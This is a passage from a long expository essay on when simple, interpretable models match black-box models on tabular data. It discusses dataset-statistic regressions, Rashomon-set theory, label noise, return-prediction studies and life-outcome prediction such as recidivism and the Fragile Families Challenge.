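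In the paper's second regression, the noise ratio's coefficient shrinks to −0.17 and its p-value rises to 0.044. N3 is no longer significant. F1v now passes the strict threshold, with a p-value of 0.0002. L1's coefficient is again positive, as are those of other measures of how poorly a linear classifier fits. The evidence that poor linear separability raises the cost is therefore more consistent than the evidence that noise lowers it. Neither result shows that the statistics can predict the cost on a new dataset, because the team fitted both regressions to all 90 datasets.

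The measured differences in accuracy between black-box and interpretable models are also uncertain. Goethals and colleagues chose the best model of each kind by its score on the test set, so both choices depended partly on luck. Luck probably raised the best black-box score more, since there were more black boxes to choose from. Many PMLB datasets are also small. The two-class tasks in the 110-dataset comparison average about 600 rows, so a test set with a quarter of the rows would have 150 cases. If exactly one model is right on 15 of those cases, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √15/150, or 2.6 percentage points. Some of the measured differences, positive and negative, may be little more than chance.

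The measured loss in accuracy also depends on which models the study compared. Its neural networks had a single hidden layer, and it included no boosted trees, so stronger black boxes might have increased the loss. But it also left out GAMs, which might have reduced the loss, and an analyst who can read a model with more than seven elements might lose less accuracy than the study suggests.

One of the paper's guidelines conflicts with its own regression. It advises analysts to train black boxes as well if the data need complex modelling and are very noisy. The first condition fits the results, but the second does not, because interpretable models lost less accuracy on noisier data. INSEAD Knowledge gives the opposite advice, that relatively simple models tend to be effective on noisy data. This is closer to the regression, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it, but the regression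 is weak evidence for either recommendation because its noise ratio does not separate noise from interactions.

### Training a small model on a black box's predictions

Goethals and colleagues also tried to reduce the accuracy loss by training small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the original labels. This can help because a black box may smooth out mislabelled or unusual cases that would distort a small model. The resulting models, known as surrogates, were slightly more accurate on average than small models trained on the original labels (p = 0.003). The gain was clearest on the datasets where a black box had outperformed the small models. The researchers found no significant difference on the others.

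The comparison favours the surrogates somewhat. The team picked the best surrogate from five methods and the best ordinary small model from three, again using test scores. One of the two extra methods, RuleFit, adds rules taken from a random forest to a linear model, so part of the gain may come from a more flexible model rather than the teacher.

More recent evidence also suggests that simplifying a black box can preserve much of its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations of a black box into predictors and finds that they lose little accuracy. It also points out that a method could score well on this test while spreading its information over forty features, which would make the explanation useless to a reader.

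### Choosing among interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses more datasets to examine a related question, whether dataset statistics can predict which interpretable method will do best. It covers nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 two-class datasets, all from PMLB. None of the sixteen is a black box, so the study cannot measure the accuracy cost. Its closest measure is the gap between a linear model and a more flexible readable one such as an EBM, which is the accuracy lost by requiring a stricter kind of interpretability.

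For regression, three of its statistics turn out to matter most:

- the strongest rank correlation between any single feature and the outcome;
- the average absolute error of a linear regression;
- the average squared error when each row's outcome is predicted from its nearest neighbour.

The researchers trained a random forest to predict the difference in score between each pair of methods from the dataset statistics. On regression tasks, it beat a constant guess for nearly every pair, except pairs of very similar methods. Linear models did worse than other methods where the linear error was high, and all the methods performed about equally well where one feature was highly correlated with the outcome. The statistics also explained 64% of the variation in the methods' average performance.

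That success is partly circular. Linear regression and nearest neighbours are two of the methods being compared, so their errors are almost direct measurements of the scores to be predicted.

On classification tasks, the same approach rarely beat a constant guess, and the statistics explained only 28% of the variation in average performance. The only distinct pattern found by splitting the datasets by each statistic was that logistic regression ranked higher when a single feature separated the classes well. The researchers argue that overlapping classes make the link between a dataset's shape and a model's score less stable. There may also be less to predict, because the EBM and CatBoost were usually almost tied on TabArena's two-class tasks, and differences that small are hard to tell apart from chance.

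Noise also did little to separate the methods. Every method did worse on regression datasets with a high nearest-neighbour error, which the study treats as a sign of noise, but only the nearest-neighbour method's performance fell much more than the others'. Noise could still lower the accuracy cost, because the study compares rankings within groups of datasets, and those can stay the same while the gaps between methods shrink.

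### Choosing among black boxes

A larger body of research covers when neural networks beat boosted trees. Both are black boxes, so this research doesn't measure the accuracy cost of interpretable models, but it shows how well patterns in dataset statistics replicate.

*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 classification datasets, using a library of 965 dataset statistics. Boosted trees did better on larger datasets, those with many rows per feature, and "irregular" ones, whose features have skewed or heavy-tailed distributions. CatBoost did relatively worse when the noise ratio was high, which matches the sign in Goethals and colleagues' regression. But the correlation was only about 0.3, so the noise ratio accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in CatBoost's relative performance.

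The choice between boosted trees and neural networks often mattered little. On about a third of the datasets, lightly tuning CatBoost improved its score more than switching between the best model of each family would have. McElfresh and colleagues also found that simple baselines matched the top algorithms on a surprisingly large number of datasets. This finding gives only limited support to interpretable models, because the baselines include random forests and support vector machines, which are hard to interpret. The linear model had an average rank of about 12 out of 19.

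Later studies have not reproduced these patterns consistently. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, found that prominent studies of tabular data had selected models poorly, overlooked strong baselines or prepared the data badly. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, searched for patterns in TabArena's 51 datasets, where the models are well tuned. After correcting for the number of dataset statistics they tested, they found none that was reliably associated with the gap between neural networks and tree-based models.

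Herre and colleagues also held out one dataset at a time and used the statistics of the others to predict which model family would perform better on it. Always guessing the more frequent winner was right 55% of the time, while predictions from dataset statistics were right at most 49%. For tabular foundation models against all other models, the simple guess was right on 40 of the 51 datasets, and predictions from the best set of statistics were right on 41. The statistics would therefore have given an analyst with one new dataset almost no help. Herre and colleagues acknowledge that, with only 51 datasets and hundreds of statistics, the study could easily have missed a real pattern.

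Studies with more datasets do find patterns, though they don't always agree. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (*OmniTabBench*, 2026) collected 3,030 datasets and ran each model with its default settings. Like McElfresh and colleagues, they found that boosted trees tended to win on tables with skewed features. But the datasets where neural networks won were larger, averaging about 8,300 rows against 6,100 for boosted trees, the reverse of the earlier finding. Across the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, an early tabular foundation model, each of the three model families won about a third of the time.

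*Beyond IID* (2026) compares boosted trees with foundation models on 142 datasets. The boosted trees did relatively better on larger datasets and on those with more columns that contain many distinct categories. When the analysis included both properties, only dataset size remained significant. Size may therefore help in choosing between these two kinds of black box, but it is little help in predicting how an interpretable model would compare with either.

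### Fitting several very different models

Most of the statistics that seem informative come from fitting a simple model. N3 is the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, and L1 comes from a linear one. An analyst can fit other models directly instead of using these errors to guess how they would perform. The evidence supports a quick test in which the analyst fits several very different models to the same training rows and checks whether they are about equally accurate on the same test rows.

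A reasonable set of models to compare on a spreadsheet-sized dataset would be a regularised linear or logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. If all four score about the same, the analyst can use the regression and lose little accuracy. An EBM that clearly beats the regression suggests curved relationships, and boosted trees that beat the EBM suggest interactions the EBM has left out. The analyst may then be able to add the missing curve or interaction to a readable model, as the researchers did with the sleep apnoea data.

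When judging whether two models have "about the same" accuracy, the analyst has to allow for chance. With 1,000 test cases, if exactly one model is right on 100 of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √100/1,000, or one percentage point, so a gap of less than about two points could easily be luck. On small datasets, repeating the comparison over many random splits gives a better idea of how much the gap varies. The analyst should also choose settings by cross-validation on the training rows, to avoid the test-set selection that affected Goethals and colleagues' estimates.

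Simple and complex models often have similar accuracy on small datasets. In *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers*, Knauer and Rodner tested 44 classification datasets with at most 500 rows. On most of them, regularised logistic regression performed about as well as pretrained neural networks and automated systems that search through many models. *PMLBmini* (2024), a benchmark of 44 small datasets, recommends trying logistic regression first and using a more complex model only when needed. Rudin complains that many researchers don't try an interpretable model at all because they believe in a general trade-off, and starting with logistic regression would require them to fit one.

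Models can agree because they all miss the same pattern, so their agreement doesn't prove that nothing better exists. On parity5+5, the 110-dataset comparison gives an AUC of 0.500 for both weighted sums and for a support vector machine, and 0.443 for boosted trees. Someone who had fitted only those four would have concluded that the outcome was unpredictable, but a random forest scored 0.971 and a neural network 0.990. On the Polish bankruptcy data, a less artificial example, the EBM and CatBoost were about equally accurate in 2025, and foundation models have since done much better than either. The test is therefore more convincing when the models work in very different ways and include the strongest black box the analyst can run. Including a strong one is now much easier than when most of these studies were done, because a foundation model can be fitted in seconds.

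## Does noise in the outcome make simple models good enough?

Simple and complex models are often about equally accurate on data about people, money and machines. One explanation is that these outcomes are partly random. A patient's recovery, for example, depends on events that hospitals don't record, so even the best possible model would often predict it wrongly. If this limit applies equally to every model, a simple one should lose little accuracy. How well this argument holds depends on what "noise" means.

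### Three kinds of noise

Label noise is randomness in the recorded outcome. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, or a clerk can enter the wrong one. Both lower the noise ceiling, the best performance any model could reach with the given features. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses "noisy" in this sense, for problems where the outcome is still random once the features are known.

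Measurement error affects the features rather than the outcome. Suppose stroke risk jumped when blood pressure passed 140, and a faulty cuff gave readings up to 10 points too high or too low. Patients with a reading of 140 would be a mixture of people above and below the threshold, so the average risk would climb gradually between readings of 130 and 150. A smooth curve would fit the readings better than the true pressures. Measurement error can therefore reduce the approximation penalty by blurring patterns that a simple model cannot express.

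Irrelevant features are columns that carry no information about the outcome, such as a patient's file number. They don't change the noise ceiling, but they give a flexible model more chance patterns to fit. In the least-squares formula pσ²/n, label noise raises σ² and irrelevant features raise p. The noise ratio in the study of 90 datasets doesn't separate these effects, which may be one reason the evidence on noise across datasets is mixed.

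### How flipped labels shrink a measured gap

Suppose a black box is wrong on 5% of cases and an interpretable model on 10%, judged against the correct labels. A careless clerk then flips each test label with a probability of 20%. The black box now appears wrong if it made a mistake and the label is intact, or if it was right and the clerk flipped the label. Its measured error is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. The same sum for the interpretable model gives 26%. If e is a model's error on correct labels and ρ is the flip rate, then

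measured error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

The first term is the same for both models, so the gap between them shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ.

| Flip rate | Black box's measured error | Interpretable model's measured error | Gap in points | Extra mistakes by the interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% | 5 | 100% |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 4 | 29% |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 3 | 13% |
| 30% | 32% | 34% | 2 | 6% |
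| 40% | 41% | 42% | 1 | 2% |

Both models are the same in every row. The interpretable model is still five points less accurate on correct labels, so noise can hide a loss of accuracy without removing it.

Whether the hidden loss of accuracy matters depends on where the noise comes from. If the labels are old diagnoses and some are mistaken, a hospital cares about the disease the patient actually has, so the true loss is five points. But if the outcome itself is partly random, the recorded label is still correct. For example, a borrower's default is real even if an unexpected job loss caused it. In that case, the three-point gap is the true difference in how often the two models' predictions come true, and noise has made the loss smaller.

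A smaller gap is also harder to detect. Suppose the interpretable model makes all of the black box's mistakes and about ten more in a test set of 200 cases. With correct labels, the black box is right on all ten of those cases. With 20% of labels flipped, it appears right on about eight and the interpretable model on about two. The expected gap is then three points, which is less than twice its standard error of about 1.6 points, so a researcher could easily conclude that the models are equally good.

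Noise in a numerical outcome adds the same amount to both models' mean squared error, so the difference between them doesn't shrink, but it is smaller relative to the total error. If two models have mean squared errors of 1 and 2, the worse model's typical error (RMSE) is 41% higher. Noise with a variance of 10 raises the mean squared errors to 11 and 12, and the worse model's RMSE is then only about 4% higher.

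The discussion so far concerns noise in the test labels after both models have been fitted. Noise in the training labels can reduce the accuracy gap between the models even when accuracy is measured on correct labels, as in the earlier break-even calculation for least squares.

### Rashomon sets

That calculation compares two models the analyst has already chosen. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) ask whether an accurate simple model exists before anyone has searched for one. Their answer uses the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

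Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L̂(f) be the training error of a model f, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest training error. For a margin θ chosen by the analyst, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the best tree has a training error of 20% and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree with a training error of at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. For a finite class, it is the share of the models in F that are nearly as good as the best one.

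Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from a complex class. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model's training error is close to the lowest true error in the complex class. If only 0.1% are good, the same guarantee takes a sample of 5,156.

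Real interpretable models are not a random sample, so the paper replaces this assumption with two others. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model whose predictions differ from its own by at most a small distance δ. The second is that the loss changes smoothly, so models with similar predictions have similar errors. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of radius δ, each centred on a complex model, then each ball contains a simple model. That simple model is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. A larger Rashomon set holds more balls and therefore more simple models.

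Some of these assumptions can't be checked in practice because the set of models with low true error depends on data nobody has. Semenova and colleagues suggest an indirect sign instead. If many different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an accurate interpretable model is more likely to succeed. This gives a theoretical reason for the quick test of fitting several very different models.

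### From noise to a simpler model

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large on tabular data. They describe four steps that lead from noisy labels to a simple model.

The first step in the path is that label noise increases the variance of the loss. A classifier's loss on a single case is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a model with error rate e has a loss variance of e(1 − e), which is largest when e is one half. Flipping labels moves every error rate towards one half and so raises the variance. For the black box with 5% error, flipping 20% of the labels raises the variance from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.1771. The paper proves that variance also increases under less uniform noise, such as labels that are less reliable for one group of people than for another.

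Higher variance then leads to worse generalisation, meaning a larger difference between training error and true error. Let L(f) be a model's true error, n the number of rows, |R| the number of models whose true error is within a chosen margin of the best, and σ² the largest loss variance among those models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ)).

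The first term depends on the number of good models and is inversely proportional to the number of rows. The second term grows with noise and shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of rows. With 1,000 rows, 10,000 good models and a δ of 0.05, raising the largest variance from 0.0475 to 0.1771 leaves the first term at 0.8 percentage points but increases the second from 3.4 to 6.6.

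The second term multiplies the variance by the logarithm of the number of models, so noise raises the bound more for a large class. Switching to a class with only 100 good models would lower the whole bound by 1.0 point at the lower variance and by 1.7 points at the higher one. The bound is an upper limit on the gap, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the gap has grown. The paper offers the bound as motivation, since calculating it requires knowing the true distribution of the data.

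An analyst who uses cross-validation will notice the poor generalisation and choose a simpler model class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this step by adding label noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a decision tree. As they added noise, trees of a fixed depth overfitted more and the chosen depth decreased.

The last step is that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, because the number of bad models grows faster with complexity than the number of good ones. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 40 full trees of depth one (ten features to split on, and four ways to label the two leaves). If no feature repeats along a path, there are 12,960 trees of depth two and about 850 million of depth three. Most of the additional trees split on unhelpful features or give leaves the wrong labels. The paper proves the result for decision trees under assumptions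 about the quality of the leaves and features. It also reports the same pattern on 19 real datasets, for trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four features.

With a larger share of good models, the analyst may find an even simpler one that is still accurate. In their 2019 experiments, Semenova and colleagues found a related pattern on all 52 datasets they tried. As the models became more complex, the best training error at first fell while the Rashomon ratio held steady or grew. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. The level of complexity at that turning point was often a good choice.

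### Adding noise to real datasets

Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, drawing 25 noisy copies of each dataset at each noise level. For each copy, they used an algorithm that lists every good sparse tree of depth four. The number of trees in the Rashomon set increased with noise on average, and because the model class was fixed, the Rashomon ratio increased too. Datasets that were already hard to predict, such as COMPAS, had more good trees than easier datasets.

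With more noise, the good trees' predictions also tended to differ more. Pattern diversity, which measures this as the average share of cases on which two sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ, rose on most of the 12 datasets and stayed about the same on two, perhaps because those were already very noisy.

Measurement error has a similar effect in ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. If each feature has random error with variance λ, a prediction multiplies each error by the feature's weight, so the errors add λ times the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error. Ridge regression adds the same penalty on purpose. Fitting the model to mismeasured features therefore shrinks its weights, and the paper proves that the Rashomon ratio rises with λ.

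### Weak points in the argument

A class of models can have a high Rashomon ratio and still predict badly, because the ratio is defined relative to the best model in that class. A class with only one model has a ratio of 1 even if that model is inaccurate. The path therefore depends on its third step, where cross-validation shows that the simpler class predicts as well as the larger one.

That step is a choice, and an analyst can respond to noise in other ways. When Semenova and colleagues repeated the simulation with boosted trees, cross-validation chose fewer trees as noise increased. The resulting model is simpler, but it may still be far too large to read. They also complain that practitioners often use black boxes on noisy data. A well-regularised black box can be about as accurate there as an interpretable model, so noise gives more reason to expect simple models to match black boxes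 than to beat them.

Random label flips also make a fixed accuracy margin more lenient. Flipping labels at rate ρ shrinks every difference in true error by the factor 1 − 2ρ, so a margin of θ on noisy labels admits the same models as a margin of θ/(1 − 2ρ) on correct ones. At a flip rate of 25%, a one-point margin admits models that are up to two points worse than the best. The Rashomon set grows at least partly for this reason. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that real datasets have between 8.0% and 38.5% label noise. If those labels were flipped at random, a one-point margin would admit models up to 1.2 points worse on correct labels at the low end of that range and up to 4.3 points worse at the high end. When the noise comes from recording errors, the extra models in the set are therefore further behind the best model than their accuracy on the noisy labels suggests.

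The theory also depends on the loss function. Semenova and colleagues note that in linear least squares, the size of the Rashomon set depends on the features, not the outcomes. Moving the weights away from their best values raises the squared error by an amount that depends only on the features, so noise in the outcome shifts the set without enlarging it. The set would grow only if the analyst widened the margin to match the noise. The experiments with flipped labels are therefore no evidence about regression, where the EBM's accuracy losses on TabArena were largest.

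The link between noise and diversity also lacks a firm mathematical basis. The 2023 paper proves an upper bound on pattern diversity and shows that this bound rises with noise, but it proves no lower bound, so diversity could in theory stay low as the upper bound rises. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence connecting noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

Noise does not make simple models good enough if none of them comes close to the right pattern. In the parity5+5 data, no single feature predicts the outcome. Flipping 20% of the labels would lower a perfect model's accuracy to 80%, while a weighted sum of single features would stay at 50%. The weighted sum would still be 30 points less accurate than the perfect model on the noisy labels, and 50 points less accurate on the correct ones.

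Rudin includes this requirement in her 2025 statement of the theory. She argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity if there is enough noise to produce many good models and a simpler class can represent the functions in the complex class sufficiently well. She adds that her idea of simplicity includes GAMs and carefully optimised decision trees, while Breiman, who believed in a trade-off, was probably thinking of linear models and the decision trees of 1984. She also accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on problems without noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph.

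The conditions are reasonable, but it is hard to tell in advance whether they hold. Rudin writes that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't, but a problem can look noisy only because nobody has found the pattern. This may have been true of the Polish bankruptcies until foundation models predicted them almost perfectly.

### A counterexample from the stock market

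Stock returns are a good test of whether noise favours simple models, because they are among the noisiest outcomes that anyone tries to predict. Models rarely explain more than 5% of the variance in returns, according to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026). Yet in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) prove, under their assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

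*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025), a set of slides, describes the main experiment. The team predicted the monthly return of the US stock market from 15 variables, such as interest rates and the ratio of dividends to prices. They turned these into up to 12,000 features, each a random weighted sum of the 15 variables passed through a sine function. They then fitted a linear model to just 12 months of data, predicted the next month's return, and moved the window forward. They used each prediction to decide how much to invest in the market that month. Kelly, who also works at the investment firm AQR, advises analysts to use as many features as they can compute.

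With 12 features and 12 months of data, generally only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights tend to be extreme. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit, and the method uses the one with the smallest weights, which makes its forecasts cautious. Kelly reports an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the largest models and much less for small ones. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return.

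Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the large model learns almost nothing from its 12 months of data. When there are more features than rows, the forecast is always a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how similar each past month's 15 variables are to the current month's. Most of these variables change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent ones, and the model in effect follows a momentum strategy. When the variables are volatile, no past month is very similar to the current one, so the model takes smaller positions. It does all this whether or not momentum is profitable.

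To test this, Nagel wrote a simple rule that does the same thing explicitly. It averages the last 12 monthly returns with weights that decline in a straight line, then divides that average by the recent variance of the 15 variables. He compared the two strategies by their information ratios. A strategy's information ratio is the average of the part of its return that the market doesn't explain, divided by the standard deviation of that part.

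| Data | 12,000-feature model | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered so that rises tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |
| Predictors with most of their information destroyed | 0.228 | 0.388 |

On the altered returns, a model that learned from the data should have stopped trading on momentum. The large model kept doing it and lost money, although the loss was not quite statistically significant (t = −1.8). In the last test, Nagel randomly reversed the direction of changes in the predictors but kept their persistence and volatility. The large model did almost as well as before, so most of its success didn't come from information in the predictors.

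The comparison on real data is biased in favor of the simple rule, because Nagel designed the rule after studying how the large model behaved and tested it on the same decades of returns. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that doesn't need such hindsight, the average return over the past 12 months. From 1931 to 2020, investing according to this average had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, compared with 0.45 for the 12,000-feature model without a penalty and 0.51 for simply holding the market. The large model's squared prediction error was about 1% higher than the 12-month average's.

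Guo and colleagues also show why so many features do so little harm. If the features have no predictive power, then in a simplified setting the large model's extra squared error is σ²/(P/T − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, P is the number of features and T is the number of months. This error equals σ² when there are twice as many features as months, and is about a thousandth of σ² when there are 1,000 times as many. When the researchers used cross-validation to choose a penalty on the weights, the model had many weights but was only about as flexible as one with 2.5 free parameters, including the constant term.

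Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings, and they distinguish between a model's nominal and effective complexity. One of their tests replaced the real predictors with artificial ones that were equally persistent. Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, which would remove the caution in turbulent times that made the strategy profitable. According to Guo and colleagues, the reply also argues that strategies based on the predictors' volatility summarise the large model better than Nagel's rule does. But such a strategy would still be a short formula. In later work, Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that standard machine learning can substantially understate how predictable returns are. That may be true, but a black box gains no accuracy advantage from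 predictability that no fitted model can exploit.

Readable rules did about as well in the market-timing experiment, so it is weak evidence against simple models. But noise doesn't necessarily favour models with only a few features. *Is sophistication a panacea?* cites Shen and Xiu (2025), who studied data with weak signals. They found that a regression that shrinks many weights can beat a forecast of zero if the shrinkage is strong enough, while LASSO, which sets most weights to exactly zero, cannot extract the signals. If the outcome depends slightly on each of hundreds of features, a model that uses only a few will miss most of what little is predictable.

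Nagel accepts that there are good reasons to expect well-regularised large models to beat artificially sparse ones. He finds the case more convincing for predicting individual stock returns, where a model can learn from thousands of companies at once. In that setting, large models did substantially better with 360 months of data than with 12, which suggests that they were learning real patterns. These returns are also extremely noisy, so noise had increased the amount of data a complex model needed without making complexity useless.

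## Why do simple models do well at predicting what happens to people?

Courts, hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies try to predict what will happen to individual people, and very simple models often do this about as well as complicated ones. One possible reason is that the outcomes depend on chance, which no model can predict. Another is that the records leave out much of what matters, so every model lacks the same information. There may also be too few records for a complex model to learn from. Better records, or more of them, could let complex models outperform simple ones if the problem is missing information or too little data, but not if it is chance.

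### Re-arrest

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people online and showed each short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants predicted who would reoffend within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial risk score. A linear model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, also came close to COMPAS's accuracy. The paper contrasts these two features with COMPAS's 137. But equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score. The result is therefore poor evidence that 135 extra features add nothing.

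Short rule lists do about as well as COMPAS. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) presents an algorithm that finds the best balance between training accuracy and number of rules. Over ten test splits, the algorithm's lists had a mean accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, and each figure varied by almost two points from split to split.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with people and got similar results. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65%, and a logistic regression on the same five facts 68%. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time, since 48% of these defendants reoffended.

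Lin and colleagues also tried richer records with ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. Classification accuracy barely changed, because most people in these datasets don't reoffend. Almost nobody's predicted risk exceeds 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction is nearly always "no", even with more information. But the extra factors helped logistic regression, a simple model, to rank people by risk. In one dataset, the half of the people it ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who reoffended, compared with 74% for an existing risk tool.

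### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of complex models on life outcomes, a contest based on a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers released 12,942 variables from birth to age nine for 4,242 families, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of them. Teams then predicted six outcomes for the other half, including the child's grades, eviction and material hardship.

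The organisers scored 160 teams by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome in the training data. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many teams. Three of its variables described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine.

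A low R² can make predictions of rare events look less useful than they are. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction. Suppose a model correctly assigns a 24% risk of eviction to a tenth of families and a 4% risk to the rest. An agency would probably value a list of families at four times the usual risk, yet the model's R² would be only about 0.06. A small difference in R² between a simple and a complex model could therefore matter in practice.

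The six outcomes might also be unrepresentative. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. They compared the best modelling procedure for each outcome with a regression on the single feature most closely associated with it. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over the one-feature regression was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. They chose the best procedure on one set of families and scored it on another, so these figures don't have the hindsight bias of many benchmark comparisons.

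One of the largest gains in R², 0.29, was for height at age 15. The one-feature regression, which used the child's sex, reached 0.33, and the best procedure reached 0.62. Adding height at age nine to the regression raised it to 0.62 as well, so the complex procedure had been better only because the simple model lacked an obvious feature.

However, the search would probably have missed any feature that matters only in combination with another, because every procedure first ranked features by how strongly each one alone was associated with the outcome, and kept at most 50. The procedures still matched the original contest's winning teams on the outcomes both had predicted, even though those teams could choose features for their models however they liked. Nobody has yet run tabular foundation models on all 484 outcomes.

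### Medicine and credit

Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction, and judged whether the design of each comparison was likely to bias the result. Machine learning had no average advantage in AUC among comparisons at low risk of bias, and was ahead only among those at high risk. We would expect this pattern if some researchers tuned flexible models on the patients they used for testing, since flexible models have more settings that can be fitted to those patients.

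The credit-scoring company FICO ran an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in 2018 using data on home-equity credit. TabArena includes a dataset of this kind, on which the EBM did almost as well as the best black box of 2025. One column in the FICO data is a consolidated risk score, so somebody had done much of the modelling before the contest began. The four-variable regression for the Fragile Families data had a similar advantage, because a child's grades at age nine summarise much of their earlier history.

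### Chance, missing information or too little data

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide a model's error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the recorded features and f̂ the fitted model, then

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical. The second is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the average outcome for such people. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. Irreducible error includes both chance and anything the records leave out, so new features can reduce it despite its name.

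To find out what the Fragile Families data had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades at 15 were far from the winning model's prediction. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error:

- Some important events happened after the last survey. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75. That term he had attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother stopped it.
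- The surveys didn't ask about some things that mattered. Lola's average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. When she was young, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning.
- Some answers were too coarse. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, but her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

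People can easily find a plausible cause once they know the outcome, although the lead interviewers didn't know the children's grades in advance. The team found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

Learning error could also be large. A linear model with 1,000 features and every pairwise interaction has 500,500 coefficients, but the contest supplied only 2,121 training families. The true relationship between childhood and grades could be too intricate for any algorithm to learn from so few cases, in which case simple and complex models could be about equally inaccurate.

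### How complete is a simple model?

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure of how much of the achievable accuracy a simple model attains:

completeness = (naive error − simple model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

The lowest possible error is the error of the best predictor anyone could build from the same features. With squared error, and the average outcome as the naive guess, a simple model's completeness is its R² divided by the best possible R². If we treat the best procedure for predicting height as the best possible, the regression on sex alone is 0.33/0.62 = 53% complete, and adding height at age nine makes it 100% complete.

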